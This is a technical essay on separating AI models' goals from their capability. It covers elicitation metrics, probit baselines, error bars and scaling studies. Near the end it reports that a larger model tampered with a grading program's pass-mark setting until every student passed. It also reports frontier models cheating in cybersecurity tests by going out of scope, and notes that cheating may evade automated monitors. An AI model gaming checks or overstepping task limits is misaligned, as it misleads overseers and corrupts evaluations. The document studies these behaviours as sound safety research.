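Measuring s_I is difficult. An agent that always runs to the right in CoinRun never tries to get the coin, so its ordinary episodes don't show how well it could get the coin if it tried. Researchers have to make it try, for instance by training it briefly on the intended goal, but this may also teach it something new.

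### Target-tuned capability and elicitation

Clymer and colleagues turned this idea into a measure for reward models, language models that judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), they tuned such models on one kind of instruction, the source, and tested them on another, the target. They assembled 69 of these shifts. Their measures use three accuracies on the target task:

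- S is the accuracy of the model tuned on source data.
- T, the *target-tuned capability*, is its accuracy when tuned on target data with the best available method.
- Z is its zero-shot accuracy, when it simply picks the response that it finds more predictable as text.

From these they calculate *elicitation* (El) and *differential elicitation* (DE):

El = S / T

DE = (S − Z) / T

Elicitation is meant to be the proportion of examples a model gets right out of those it is capable of getting right. For example, a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, tuned to judge Python programming, reached 84% accuracy on questions about US history. Its elicitation was 87%, which implies that the proportion it was capable of getting right, T, was about 97%.

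Shah and colleagues' definition of capability did not specify how much tuning to allow. Clymer and colleagues limited tuning to 650 examples. They tried seven tuning methods and used the best one for each target.

Differential elicitation (DE) measures how much a tuning method adds to what the model does by default, so a model that already judges every response correctly has a DE of zero. If larger models had better defaults, their DE could fall even as their behaviour improved. Elicitation is therefore better for comparing goals across model sizes.

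Both measures depend on T, and Clymer and colleagues point out several problems with it, including that tuning may teach a skill instead of revealing one. A LLaMA model with only 7 billion parameters reached 99% on hard puzzles about ranking materials by density, and they suspect that it learned a routine for these puzzles during tuning. Then T is too high and El too low, so a lack of skill looks like a wrong goal. If larger models learn more from 650 examples than smaller ones, the error will also vary with size.

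A tuned model can also exploit cues in the target data. In the tests of sycophancy, where a model should not simply agree with the user, certain prompts revealed the correct answers. Clymer and colleagues therefore measured T on similar "reference" data without those prompts. They add that even a high T doesn't show that a model has an abstract concept of following instructions.

For the 30-billion-parameter model, T was close to 100% on most shifts and had almost no correlation with S. Dividing by T therefore changed little. Unless tuning taught many of the skills, most of this model's errors were not due to inability.

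### Correcting for guesses

The definition of elicitation assumes that a model answers correctly only when it is capable of doing so. But a model that guesses between two responses is right half the time, so its El is near 0.5 if T is near 1, and higher if T is lower.

A simple correction is to assume that a model knows the answer to a fraction κ of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then κ + (1 − κ)/2, so κ is twice the accuracy minus 1. Dividing the κ for S by the κ for T gives a chance-corrected elicitation:

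El* = (S − 1/2) / (T − 1/2)

With k answer choices, 1/k replaces 1/2. The correction matters most for weak results, as these values for a T of 95% show:

| S | El | El* |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 72.5% | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| 27.5% | 0.29 | −0.50 |

For the model tuned on Python, the correction lowers elicitation on US history from 87% to about 73%. A negative El* means the model picks the wrong response more often than a guesser would, which a wrong goal can cause. Without the correction, an El of 0.29 looks like weak success instead.

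Even the corrected measure can't fully separate goals from skill. Suppose the proxy favours the wrong response in every pair. If a model follows the intended goal in a proportion I of pairs, follows the proxy in a proportion P and guesses in the remaining N, then

S = I + N/2, and so 2S − 1 = I − P

Accuracy therefore measures only the difference between I and P. The small agent from the first example (rates of 30, 30 and 40), the large agent (45, 45 and 10) and a model that always guesses would all score 50% on such a test.

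Adding a third response that serves neither goal would help separate guessing from pursuit of either goal. If guesses are spread evenly over the three responses, N is three times the rate at which the model picks the third one. The researcher can then subtract N/3 from the rate of each of the other two responses to get I and P.

### Broader measures of capability

Target-tuned capability requires tuning every model on every shifted task. A baseline across many models is easier to fit with one capability score per model. For agents in mazes or CoinRun, the completion rate in the training environments can serve as that score. For language models there are several broader scales:

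| Measure | What it captures | Includes skills from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark index | Combined results on many tests | Yes |
| Time horizon | Length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | Yes |
| Perplexity | How well the model predicts text after pretraining | No |

The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe a benchmark index of the same name from the research organization Epoch AI. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that puts model ability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. This method resembles the model of skill and difficulty that Recht and colleagues used to explain accuracy on the line. The index can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

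However, an index may reflect a model's goals as well as its ability. If some of its benchmarks reward a model for doing what the user meant, better goals will raise the index. The baseline will then predict better behaviour, and the measured excess over the baseline will shrink.

Time horizons come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They are easy to interpret but can be imprecise for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. The test had too few tasks hard enough for this model. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,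 Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

It is also unclear how well a time horizon measures general capability. The forum post *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* argues that METR's longer tasks tend to require more specialized knowledge, so the measure combines the ability to sustain long tasks with expertise. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update found models weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. A long horizon on software tasks may be weak evidence that a model has the skill a particular test of goals requires.

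The scales can also show capability growing at different rates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while time horizons accelerated by 40% in October of that year. A goal score that rose steadily over the same period would follow a different curve when plotted against each scale.

Perplexity equals e raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes it as a common measure of progress across AI developers. It doesn't require questions with right answers, and it keeps measuring improvement after an exam would have become too easy.

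The main limitation of perplexity is that it measures only the raw pretrained model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, explains that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code, solve science problems and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that it misses much of what makes finished models capable.

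Perplexity can miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If o3 reached the intended goal more often in some test, the whole improvement would look like better goals under a baseline that used perplexity, even if o3 was only more skilful.

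Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much scores on Epoch's index improve without a change in perplexity, using 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Perplexity and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight models were improving overall. The estimate covers only 18 months of open-weight models, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed ones.

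Perplexity is also hard to compare between developers. Models divide text into tokens differently, so their losses per token are not directly comparable, and Ivanov had to adjust for this. Perplexity also depends on the text used. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's published figures cover 13 of its own models on a fixed sample of its own code. Other researchers cannot compare their models with these without access to that code.

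Perplexity leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which can also be an advantage in a study of goals. Reinforcement learning shapes both what a model can do and what it tries to do, and a capability index may reflect both. Perplexity works best for comparing models of different sizes that went through the same later training, where it can stand for the capability that comes from scale. For finished models from different developers, an index is safer, with target-tuned capability as a check that each model can do the task. If a model shows an excess relative to perplexity but none relative to an index, it may have gained only skill from reinforcement learning, or its better goals may already have raised its index score. Testing the model on the intended goal after brief tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

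## Fitting a baseline for goals and computing the excess

Once a laboratory can score goals and capability separately, it can relate the two scores across many models and check whether a particular model pursues the intended goal more often than its capability predicts. No published study appears to have done this for goal misgeneralization, so the procedure below is new. It adapts the method that Taori and colleagues used for image classifiers, and all the goal scores in the examples are invented.

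### The procedure

1. Choose a shift that separates the intended goal from the proxy, such as moving the coin in CoinRun.
2. Measure each model's capability, x, without using the goal test. For a game-playing agent, x could be the share of ordinary training levels it completes.
3. Measure y, the share of competent episodes under the shift that end at the intended goal.
4. Choose a baseline population of ordinary models and fit the line probit(y) = a + b · probit(x) to their scores.
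5. Subtract the y that the line predicts for a model from the y the model achieved. Call the difference the model's excess goal robustness.

Step 1 needs a check that failures under the shift come from the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* separates "distinguishing" levels, where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour, from levels where they don't. It also scores agents on the proxy goal, which wasn't used in training. Agents that do badly on the intended goal but well on the proxy still have the skill to pursue a goal. In one environment the proxy was hard to define, so the researchers counted the keys each agent carried. No distinguishing level had more than three chests within reach, so an agent with more than three keys was probably collecting keys for their own sake. The levels where the two goals agree are a natural place to measure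 x.

Step 2 leaves the goal test out of the capability score, because otherwise the goal score would be partly predicted from itself. Ruan likewise left GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, out of the capability score when predicting results on it.

The share in step 3 already removes skill's direct effect on how many episodes end at either goal. A baseline is still needed because more capable models may also be better at recognizing the intended goal, as in the two-feature example.

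In step 4, a score of 0% or 100% is a problem because its probit is infinite. A simple fix is to add one success and one failure to every count, so that 200 successes in 200 episodes become 201 in 202, or 99.5%. A probit regression on the raw counts also works, and it gives more weight to models with more episodes.

### A worked example

Suppose the fit gives a = −0.5 and b = 0.8. A small model with x = 0.80 has a capability probit of 0.842. The line predicts a goal probit of 0.8 × 0.842 − 0.5 = 0.173, which converts back to 57%. A large model with x = 0.95 has a capability probit of 1.645, so its predicted goal probit is 0.816, or 79%. The table gives two possible results for the large model:

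| | Small model | Large model, case A | Large model, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability x | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Predicted y | 56.9% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Measured y | 57% | 80% | 88% |
| Excess | +0.1 points | +0.7 points | +8.7 points |

In case A, the large model pursues the intended goal 23 points more often than the small one, but the line predicts 22.4 of those points from capability alone. In case B, the gain is 31 points and the line again predicts 22.4, which leaves an excess of about 9 points.

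Reporting the excess on the probit scale as well helps because a percentage point means more near 100% than near 50%. In case B, the excess on that scale is 0.36. The excess can also be expressed as capability. An ordinary model would need x = 98.2% to reach the same 88%, so the large model behaves like an ordinary model with about a third as many failures on the capability test as it has. Ruan similarly expresses a language model's capability as the amount of computation a reference family would need to match it.

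### Error bars

Suppose the laboratory runs enough episodes to get 200 competent ones from each model. For an agent that reaches either goal 70% of the time, that takes about 286 episodes. The standard error of a share y from n independent episodes is

√(y(1 − y)/n)

For y = 88% and n = 200, the standard error is 2.3 points, so the 95% margin of error is ±4.5 points. For y = 80%, the margin is ±5.5 points, far larger than the 0.7-point excess in case A.

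This formula makes small tests look more precise than they are. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many small evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives a margin of zero. They recommend the Wilson score interval, which avoids these problems, or a Bayesian interval. For 176 successes in 200 episodes, the Wilson interval runs from 82.8% to 91.8%, which is close to the formula's interval at this sample size.

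Episodes that resemble each other are a bigger problem. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for benchmarks with groups of related questions. (This is a different Miller from the one who led the work on accuracy on the line.) On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error was about three times as large once the calculation allowed for the grouping. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, gives a formula for this effect from survey research:

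design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. Suppose the 200 episodes are ten attempts at each of 20 levels, with ρ = 0.3. The design effect is then 3.7, so the 200 episodes carry as much information as 54 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from ±4.5 to ±8.7 points. Using 200 different levels would avoid this loss. Every model should also be tested on the same levels, so that an unusually hard set lowers the baseline as well as the score of the model under test.

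The line is uncertain too, because another set of ordinary models would give a slightly different one. Taori and colleagues estimated this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They refitted the line 1,000 times, each time to models drawn at random from their baseline population, with repeats allowed. For goals, a laboratory would record each refitted line's prediction at x = 0.95 and take the range that contains the middle 95% of these predictions.

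For an idea of the result, take 20 baseline models with an average capability probit of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Let their goal probits scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard formula for a fitted line, which a bootstrap should roughly reproduce, gives a margin of ±3.1 points at x = 0.95. The margins for case B are then:

| Source of error | 95% margin |
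|---|---|
| 200 independent episodes | ±4.5 points |
| The fitted line | ±3.1 points |
| Both | ±5.5 points |
| Both, with ten attempts at each of 20 levels | ±9.2 points |

With independent episodes, the excess of 8.7 points is clearly above zero. With repeated levels, it is not.

Even a clear excess shows only that this one model lies above the line, and ordinary models also scatter above and below it. With the scatter assumed here, about 95% of ordinary models with x = 0.95 would score between 69% and 87%. A single large model at 88% is barely outside that range, so a claim about large models in general needs results from several large models.

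Errors in x are less obvious, because they bias the result instead of only widening the margin. Random error in the capability scores flattens a fitted line. If it made up a tenth of the variance in the measured capability probits, the slope would fall from 0.8 to 0.72. The prediction at x = 0.95 would drop from 79.3% to 77.4%, and large models as a group would show an excess of about 2 points unrelated to their goals. Capability episodes usually take little compute, so the simplest remedy is to run many more of them than goal episodes.

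### Choosing the baseline population

If the baseline models differ only in size, their capability rises with size, so the fit attributes any effect of size to capability, as in the example with two features. In case B, a line fitted to just the small and large models would have a slope of 1.24 instead of 0.8, and the 9-point excess would disappear.

Capability therefore has to vary for reasons besides size. A laboratory can train models of each size for different lengths of time and on random fractions of the training data. Shi and colleagues used random fractions of the data to get a wide range of accuracies for their baseline. For image classifiers, Miller and colleagues found that size, training time and amount of data all move models along the same line. Nobody has shown this for goals, and the laboratory wants to find out whether size moves models along the line there too.

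Four sizes, three training times and three fractions of the data would give 36 models. The laboratory can then add size to the fit:

probit(y) = a + b · probit(x) + c · log₁₀(size)

The coefficient c is the change in the goal probit for a tenfold increase in size at the same capability. If the large model in case B has 100 times as many parameters as the small one, and size explains its whole excess, c is about 0.18. If size affects the goal probit only through capability, c is zero.

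The most informative models in this design are large ones stopped early in training. A large model stopped at x = 0.80 has the same capability as the fully trained small model, so the line predicts 57% for both. If the large model scores well above that, capability cannot explain the difference. Without large and small models of similar capability, the laboratory has to extend a line fitted to weak models to strong ones, and a bend in the true relationship would look like an excess.

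Stopping early has complications of its own:

- Half-finished models could raise the baseline and hide a real excess in finished ones, given the mid-training peak in effective robustness that Andreassen and colleagues found in fine-tuning. Training from scratch, or varying the amount of data instead, would reduce this risk.
- The slope can differ within a single training run, so Teney and colleagues recommend examining each run separately.

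A laboratory should fit one line to the models that vary in training time and another to those that vary in the amount of data. If the two lines differ, no single baseline exists and the excess depends on how the laboratory varied capability.

The population used to fit the baseline also defines what counts as ordinary. Awadalla and colleagues fit theirs to fully fine-tuned models, so those models had an average effective robustness of about zero. For goals, the population should exclude models whose training was meant to correct the goal, such as agents that saw randomly placed coins. Those models should be kept for checking the method.

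Advice on how many models to use varies widely. Ruan found that 12 well-chosen language models, taken as whole families, reproduced most of the results from 47 on how performance scales. Salaudeen and colleagues kept adding models until one more changed the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy by less than 1%, which took 610 models for tissue slides and 1,010 for photographs of objects. A laboratory could train hundreds of small maze agents but not hundreds of large language models, so for language models it would have to choose carefully and accept wide error bars.

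### Scores near 100%

The probit scale stretches differences near 100%, so small changes in a high capability score have large effects on the prediction. With the same line as before, increasing x from 0.99 to 0.999, less than one percentage point, raises the predicted y from 91% to 98%.

Few tests can measure such a difference. A model that completes 198 of 200 levels has a Wilson interval from 96.4% to 99.7%, and the baseline predicts a y of 83% at the lower end and 96% at the upper end. A measured y of 90% could therefore be anything from an excess of 7 points to a shortfall of 6. Over 5,000 levels, a model with x = 0.99 would fail about 50 times and one with x = 0.999 about 5 times, which is enough to tell them apart.

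A harder capability test is usually better than a longer one. If the strongest model completes about 90% of the levels, the whole population lies where the probit scale changes slowly. For language models, a laboratory can instead replace probit(x) in the formula with a capability index that has no upper limit.

Goal scores also need to be well below 100%. If the line predicts 98%, no model can have an excess of more than 2 points, however good its goals are. A shift that makes models more likely to pursue the proxy would lower scores across the whole population and make differences visible again.

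### Model families and repeated runs

Models from different developers may follow different lines because their training data differ. Suppose a second family has the same slope but an intercept of −0.2 instead of −0.5. A model on the second line with x = 0.95 would score 87%, an excess of 7.5 points over the first family's line. If most of the large models came from the second family, the excess would look like an effect of size.

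The cleanest solution is to compare models trained on the same data, which tend to share one curve whatever their size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports this for language models on a wide range of tasks, although the curves vary greatly between tasks and don't always rise. When a laboratory has to combine families, it can give each its own intercept and compare large and small models within families. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that ignoring systematic differences between families can make predictions less accurate. Separate intercepts only work if each family contains several models with different capabilities.

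Models from one family also share data, code and design choices, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated models. A bootstrap that draws individual models treats them as independent, which makes the error bars too narrow. Drawing whole families is better, but it needs many families, because four allow only 35 different combinations.

Statisticians call such groups clusters, and they disagree about how many are enough. *GYROval* treats each language model as a cluster and cites a usual minimum of about 50. It notes that with 11 to 20 models, a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, no number is safe, since 20 clusters can be enough in favourable cases but 200 can be too few in unfavourable ones.

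According to the guide, the usual standard error is especially unreliable when a treatment occurs in only one cluster, and it can be too small by a factor of five or more. A study whose large models all came from one developer would have this problem. The guide recommends leaving out one cluster at a time and reporting how the estimate changes. If the excess disappears when one model family is left out, the result reflects that family rather than size.

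Retraining the same model can also change the result a lot. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on familiar data stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. A model that uses shared words as a proxy for implication fails this test, and accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. All the runs had nearly the same x, so no baseline could have predicted these differences.

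Results may vary more between training runs for large models than for small ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a language task. The standard deviation of the test error between runs was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. If this pattern is general, a laboratory that trains only one model of each size, often because of cost, would have its least reliable measurement for the largest model, where reliability matters most.

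The remedy is to train several models with different random seeds at each size and treat the run, not the episode, as the unit of analysis. If y varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of ten runs would have a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points. Ten runs would barely be enough to detect the excess in case B, even if the baseline were known perfectly, and more episodes per run would hardly help.

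### When the line bends or slopes downwards

A straight line on the probit scale is an assumption, and a good fit does not prove it. Mania and Sra fitted two joined line segments to raw accuracies and got about as good a fit, but the two methods may give different predictions for a model more capable than any in the population. A laboratory should use both and treat an excess that appears with only one of them as unproven.

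Researchers can also test the baseline's predictions on models they left out of the fit. Ruan fitted curves to 47 weaker language models, checked them on 30 stronger ones and published predictions for models that did not yet exist. A laboratory could likewise publish its capability measure, baseline population and fitted line before testing its largest model, so that it could not later choose the baseline that gives the excess it prefers.

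The slope may be negative if more capable models in the baseline population pursue the proxy more effectively. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* describes a case where the more capable model behaved worse. Agents had to grade student work under a fixed policy and were under pressure to report a pass rate of at least 85%. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model ran the grading program as documented and got 71%. The 120-billion-parameter model read the program's code, found the setting that controlled the pass mark, and tried different values until every student passed. In other cases in the benchmark, the larger model identified the consequences of a shortcut and refused to take it, so the sign of the slope has to be measured for each test.

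The excess is easy to misread when the slope is negative. Suppose the fitted line is probit(y) = 0.6 − 0.8 · probit(x), which predicts 47% for the small model and 24% for the large one. If the large model scores 40%, it has an excess of 16 points but still pursues the intended goal less often than an ordinary small model. A positive excess means that a model's goals are better than expected for its capability, not that it is safer, so a laboratory should always report y next to the excess.

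The overall slope can also be positive when the slope for part of the test data is negative, as it was in the chest X-rays that Salaudeen and colleagues examined. A laboratory should therefore fit a separate line for each kind of test level, such as CoinRun levels with the coin on the agent's path and levels with it off the path. If the slopes have opposite signs, the overall excess depends on how many levels of each kind the test contains, so only the separate results are meaningful.

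## What measurements across model sizes show

Several studies have compared related behaviour across models of different sizes or generations, but none fits a capability baseline to a score for goals. In GENIES, which comes closest, Clymer and colleagues measured how well their reward models judged responses after a distribution shift and how well the same models could do after tuning on the target task. The other studies control for capability less directly or not at all.

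### Reward models from 3 to 30 billion parameters

Clymer and colleagues tuned models with 3, 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters and tested them on two groups of shifts. "Extreme" shifts change the material a great deal, for instance from easy problems to hard ones or from English to Spanish, without targeting any particular failure. "Probing" shifts break a specific proxy, so they are closer to moving the coin in CoinRun. In one, the better response is always the shorter one in the tuning data and always the longer one in the test. In another, the user gives an instruction and mentions a $100 reward for disobeying it.

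A tenfold increase in parameters improved reward models' accuracy on the extreme shifts, which test them on unfamiliar material, but not their average accuracy on the probing shifts, which are built to separate following instructions from something that resembles it. Gains on some probing shifts could have offset losses on others, so the average doesn't rule out an effect of size on individual proxies.

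The study only partly controls for capability. On the extreme shifts, target-tuned capability (accuracy after tuning on the target task) also rose with model size, so some of the improvement on them may come from greater capability. Capability explains much less about which shifts the models failed on, since the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy across the shifts had a correlation of less than 0.07 with its target-tuned capability.

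Zero-shot accuracy was a far better predictor, with a correlation of 0.7. The tuned model picked the response that followed the instruction on 66% of the test examples, but it picked the response that the untuned model found more predictable as text (the zero-shot choice) on 70%.

Predictability might therefore be the proxy. Good responses in the tuning data tend to be more predictable, because there are many ways to get an answer wrong and few to get it right. Clymer and colleagues reasoned that if the models had learned to reward predictable text, their errors should have overlapped most with the zero-shot errors when predictability was a reliable cue in the tuning data. They found a correlation of only 0.2 between this overlap and the cue's reliability. They suggest instead that tuning picks up features common in the original training text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, but they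 consider the evidence for this weak.

The overlap between the tuned and untuned models' errors also grew with size. Clymer and colleagues measured it as the share of examples that both models got wrong, out of all those that at least one got wrong. The growth could mean that larger models rely more on what they absorbed before tuning, which would be worrying, but it could also come from greater skill alone. Suppose that out of 100 examples, both versions of a small model get the same 20 wrong because of a shared proxy, and each gets 15 others wrong through lack of skill, with no overlap among those. The shared errors are then 20 out of 50, or 40%. If a larger model has the same 20 proxy errors but only 5 others in each version, the share rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%, even though the proxy misleads the larger model no more often than the small one.

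Models of different sizes failed on much the same shifts. Across all 69 shifts, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy correlated at 0.74 with the 3-billion model's, 0.90 with the 7-billion model's and 0.95 with the 13-billion model's. A laboratory could therefore use small models to find shifts on which larger ones are likely to fail, at least within this narrow range of sizes.

The results also depended on the tuning method. On the 15 hardest shifts, LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, averaged 94% ID accuracy but added only 4 percentage points of differential elicitation, the improvement over the zero-shot model relative to capability. Mass Mean Shift, which judges responses by a direction in the model's internal activity, had a lower ID accuracy of 86% but added 12 points. Comparisons across model sizes therefore have to use the same tuning method.

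The models date from 2023, which is old for this field, and all four sizes lie within a single order of magnitude. They also only choose between two responses and never have to pursue a goal, so the test has no counterpart to an agent that runs competently past the coin. Clymer and colleagues warn that reward models may generalize differently from models that write text.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

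A wrong goal should lead a model to the same kind of wrong outcome again and again, while a lapse of skill may lead anywhere. Hägele and colleagues measured consistent errors (bias) and inconsistent ones (variance) separately by giving each model the same question at least 30 times. They define

error-incoherence = variance / total error

A value of 0 means that all of a model's errors are consistent, and a value of 1 means that none are.

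For a goal test with two outcomes the split is simple. Let p be the probability that an agent ends at the wrong goal in a particular level. Under squared error, its expected error there is

p = p² + p(1 − p)

where p² is the consistent part and p(1 − p) the inconsistent part. Two invented agents show why this matters for counting wrong goals:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of going to the proxy | 100% in half the levels, 0% in the rest | 50% in every level |
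| Overall rate | 50% | 50% |
| Consistent part | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Inconsistent part | 0 | 0.25 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 50% |

With only one attempt per level, agents A and B look identical. Agent A reliably pursues the proxy whenever some feature of the level triggers it, and a researcher could identify that feature. Agent B has no settled preference. If small models resembled B and large models resembled A, the rate of misgeneralization would be flat across sizes even though behaviour became much more goal-directed.

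Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They sorted the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. As size increased, bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions. Variance fell quickly on easy questions but much more slowly on hard ones. This difference explains the noisy trend towards less consistent errors on the hardest questions.

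A change in error-incoherence does not show how the number of consistent errors changed. Suppose a small model's error on hard questions is 0.40, of which 0.30 is consistent, and a large model's is 0.12, of which 0.06 is consistent. Error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, while consistent error falls by four-fifths. A researcher counting wrong goals needs both error-incoherence and the amount of consistent error, though neither corrects for capability.

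An experiment with synthetic data comes closer to measuring goals. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers of various sizes to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, and then let the models run on their own outputs. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to follow a long sequence of steps reliably. This result is encouraging for scale, but every training example pointed to the right minimum, so the data contained no proxy that could have taught a large model the wrong objective.

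The same gap affects the benchmarks. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the distance between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the distance between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe their tasks had little of the second part, and they worry that it would dominate where the objective is badly chosen. Goal misgeneralization can arise even with a well-chosen objective, as it did in CoinRun, where only the coin brought a reward. It would appear in the first part, but only on a test that separated the proxy from the objective, which exam questions don't do.

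The most robust finding is that the longer models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their errors became. This held even when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. On a safety-test question about the model's own disconnection, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample. A test with only one sample would have recorded one of these responses as the model's disposition. Averaging over several attempts reduces the variance, and in an experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini it did so without changing the bias.

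In their summary, Hägele and colleagues take their results as some evidence that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. The evidence supports this view for errors on long, difficult tasks with known answers. It has not been tested in situations where a learned proxy conflicts with the intended goal.

### A robustness gain that a line predicts

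The claim that larger models are more robust often rests on raw scores. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language models in *ThinkBench* on questions from mathematics and science exams and on rewritten versions with the same answers. The questions included 500 from AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. For each question, they moved the problem into a new scenario and made three altered copies with typos or irrelevant sentences. They report that models with more parameters were generally more robust, especially in the Llama 3.1 family, and that the number of parameters is crucial for robustness.

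They measured robustness by the percentage of its original score that a model lost, which doesn't control for capability. But their published scores are enough to fit a baseline. On the probit scale, an ordinary least-squares fit to the 16 models gives

probit(rewritten) = 0.93 · probit(original) − 0.31

with an R² of 0.996. The table applies it to the two families in which the models differ mainly in size:

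| Model | Original | Rewritten | Share of score lost | Line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 8.7% | 34% | 8.8% | −0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.4% | 31.8% | 25% | 31.2% | +0.6 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.2% | 2.1% | 34% | 2.1% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.2% | 4.5% | 27% | 4.0% | +0.5 points |

The larger Llama model lost 25% of its score, compared with 34% for the smaller one. The line predicts almost the same improvement, from 33% to 26%, for any model with the same increase in original accuracy. The remaining difference is 0.6 points, well within the margin of error for 500 questions. In this family, the larger model's apparent gain in robustness therefore comes from its higher accuracy.

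The result is less clear for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The small Llama model scored 1.3 points below a line fitted in the same way, and the large one scored 2.3 points above it. This difference could be a real effect of size, but each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The small model also scored 20% on these four-choice questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, so its result is little evidence about robustness.

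The two models furthest from the AIME line are both reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-preview was 4 points above it and s1.1-32B was 5 points below, while every other model was within 3 points. The two had nearly the same accuracy on the original questions, 74% and 75%, but scored 66% and 57% on the rewritten ones, so something other than capability separates them. Attributing the gap to size would require knowing how many parameters o1-preview has.

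Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because a model gets full credit for the three altered copies only if it solves all of them. A model that solves any version of a question with 80% probability, independently each time, solves all three only 51% of the time. Averaging that with its 80% on the new scenario gives a score of 66%, even if rewriting has no effect. Huang and colleagues also suspect that some models saw the original questions in training. That would raise both the original score and the prediction based on it, so a model that had memorized more would seem less robust than it was.

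ThinkBench uses harder versions of the same questions and contains no competing goal. But its raw trend across model sizes, which looked like a property of large models, almost vanished once a baseline was applied, and raw trends in goal misgeneralization could mislead in the same way.

Results are also mixed when an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that make a model misbehave. In a scaling study by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, larger language models were not consistently more robust to such attacks without explicit safety training. Size may well make safety training more effective, but that would not mean that size alone makes models robust.

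### Cheating and conflicting goals

More recent studies measure what capable agents do when following a task's rules would keep them from completing it. These tests come closer to measuring a wrong goal than rewritten exam questions do. In training, completing the task usually coincides with doing what the developer intended, so task completion can serve as a proxy for the intended goal.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. The models had to hack into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of text, within stated limits. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an attempt as cheating if the model goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Every model sometimes cheated, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system that was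 not the target. The cheating rate showed no clear trend with capability, which UK AISI takes as a sign that training methods, and not just capability, substantially shape the behaviour.

This comparison relates a rate of unwanted behaviour directly to capability, although without a fitted line. If the baseline is flat, a model's excess is its own rate minus the average, with no correction needed. But trends within each developer's model family could cancel out and leave no trend across developers. The cheating counts also come from an automated monitor, and UK AISI treats them as lower bounds. If stronger models cheat in ways that are harder to detect, the true trend could slope upwards.

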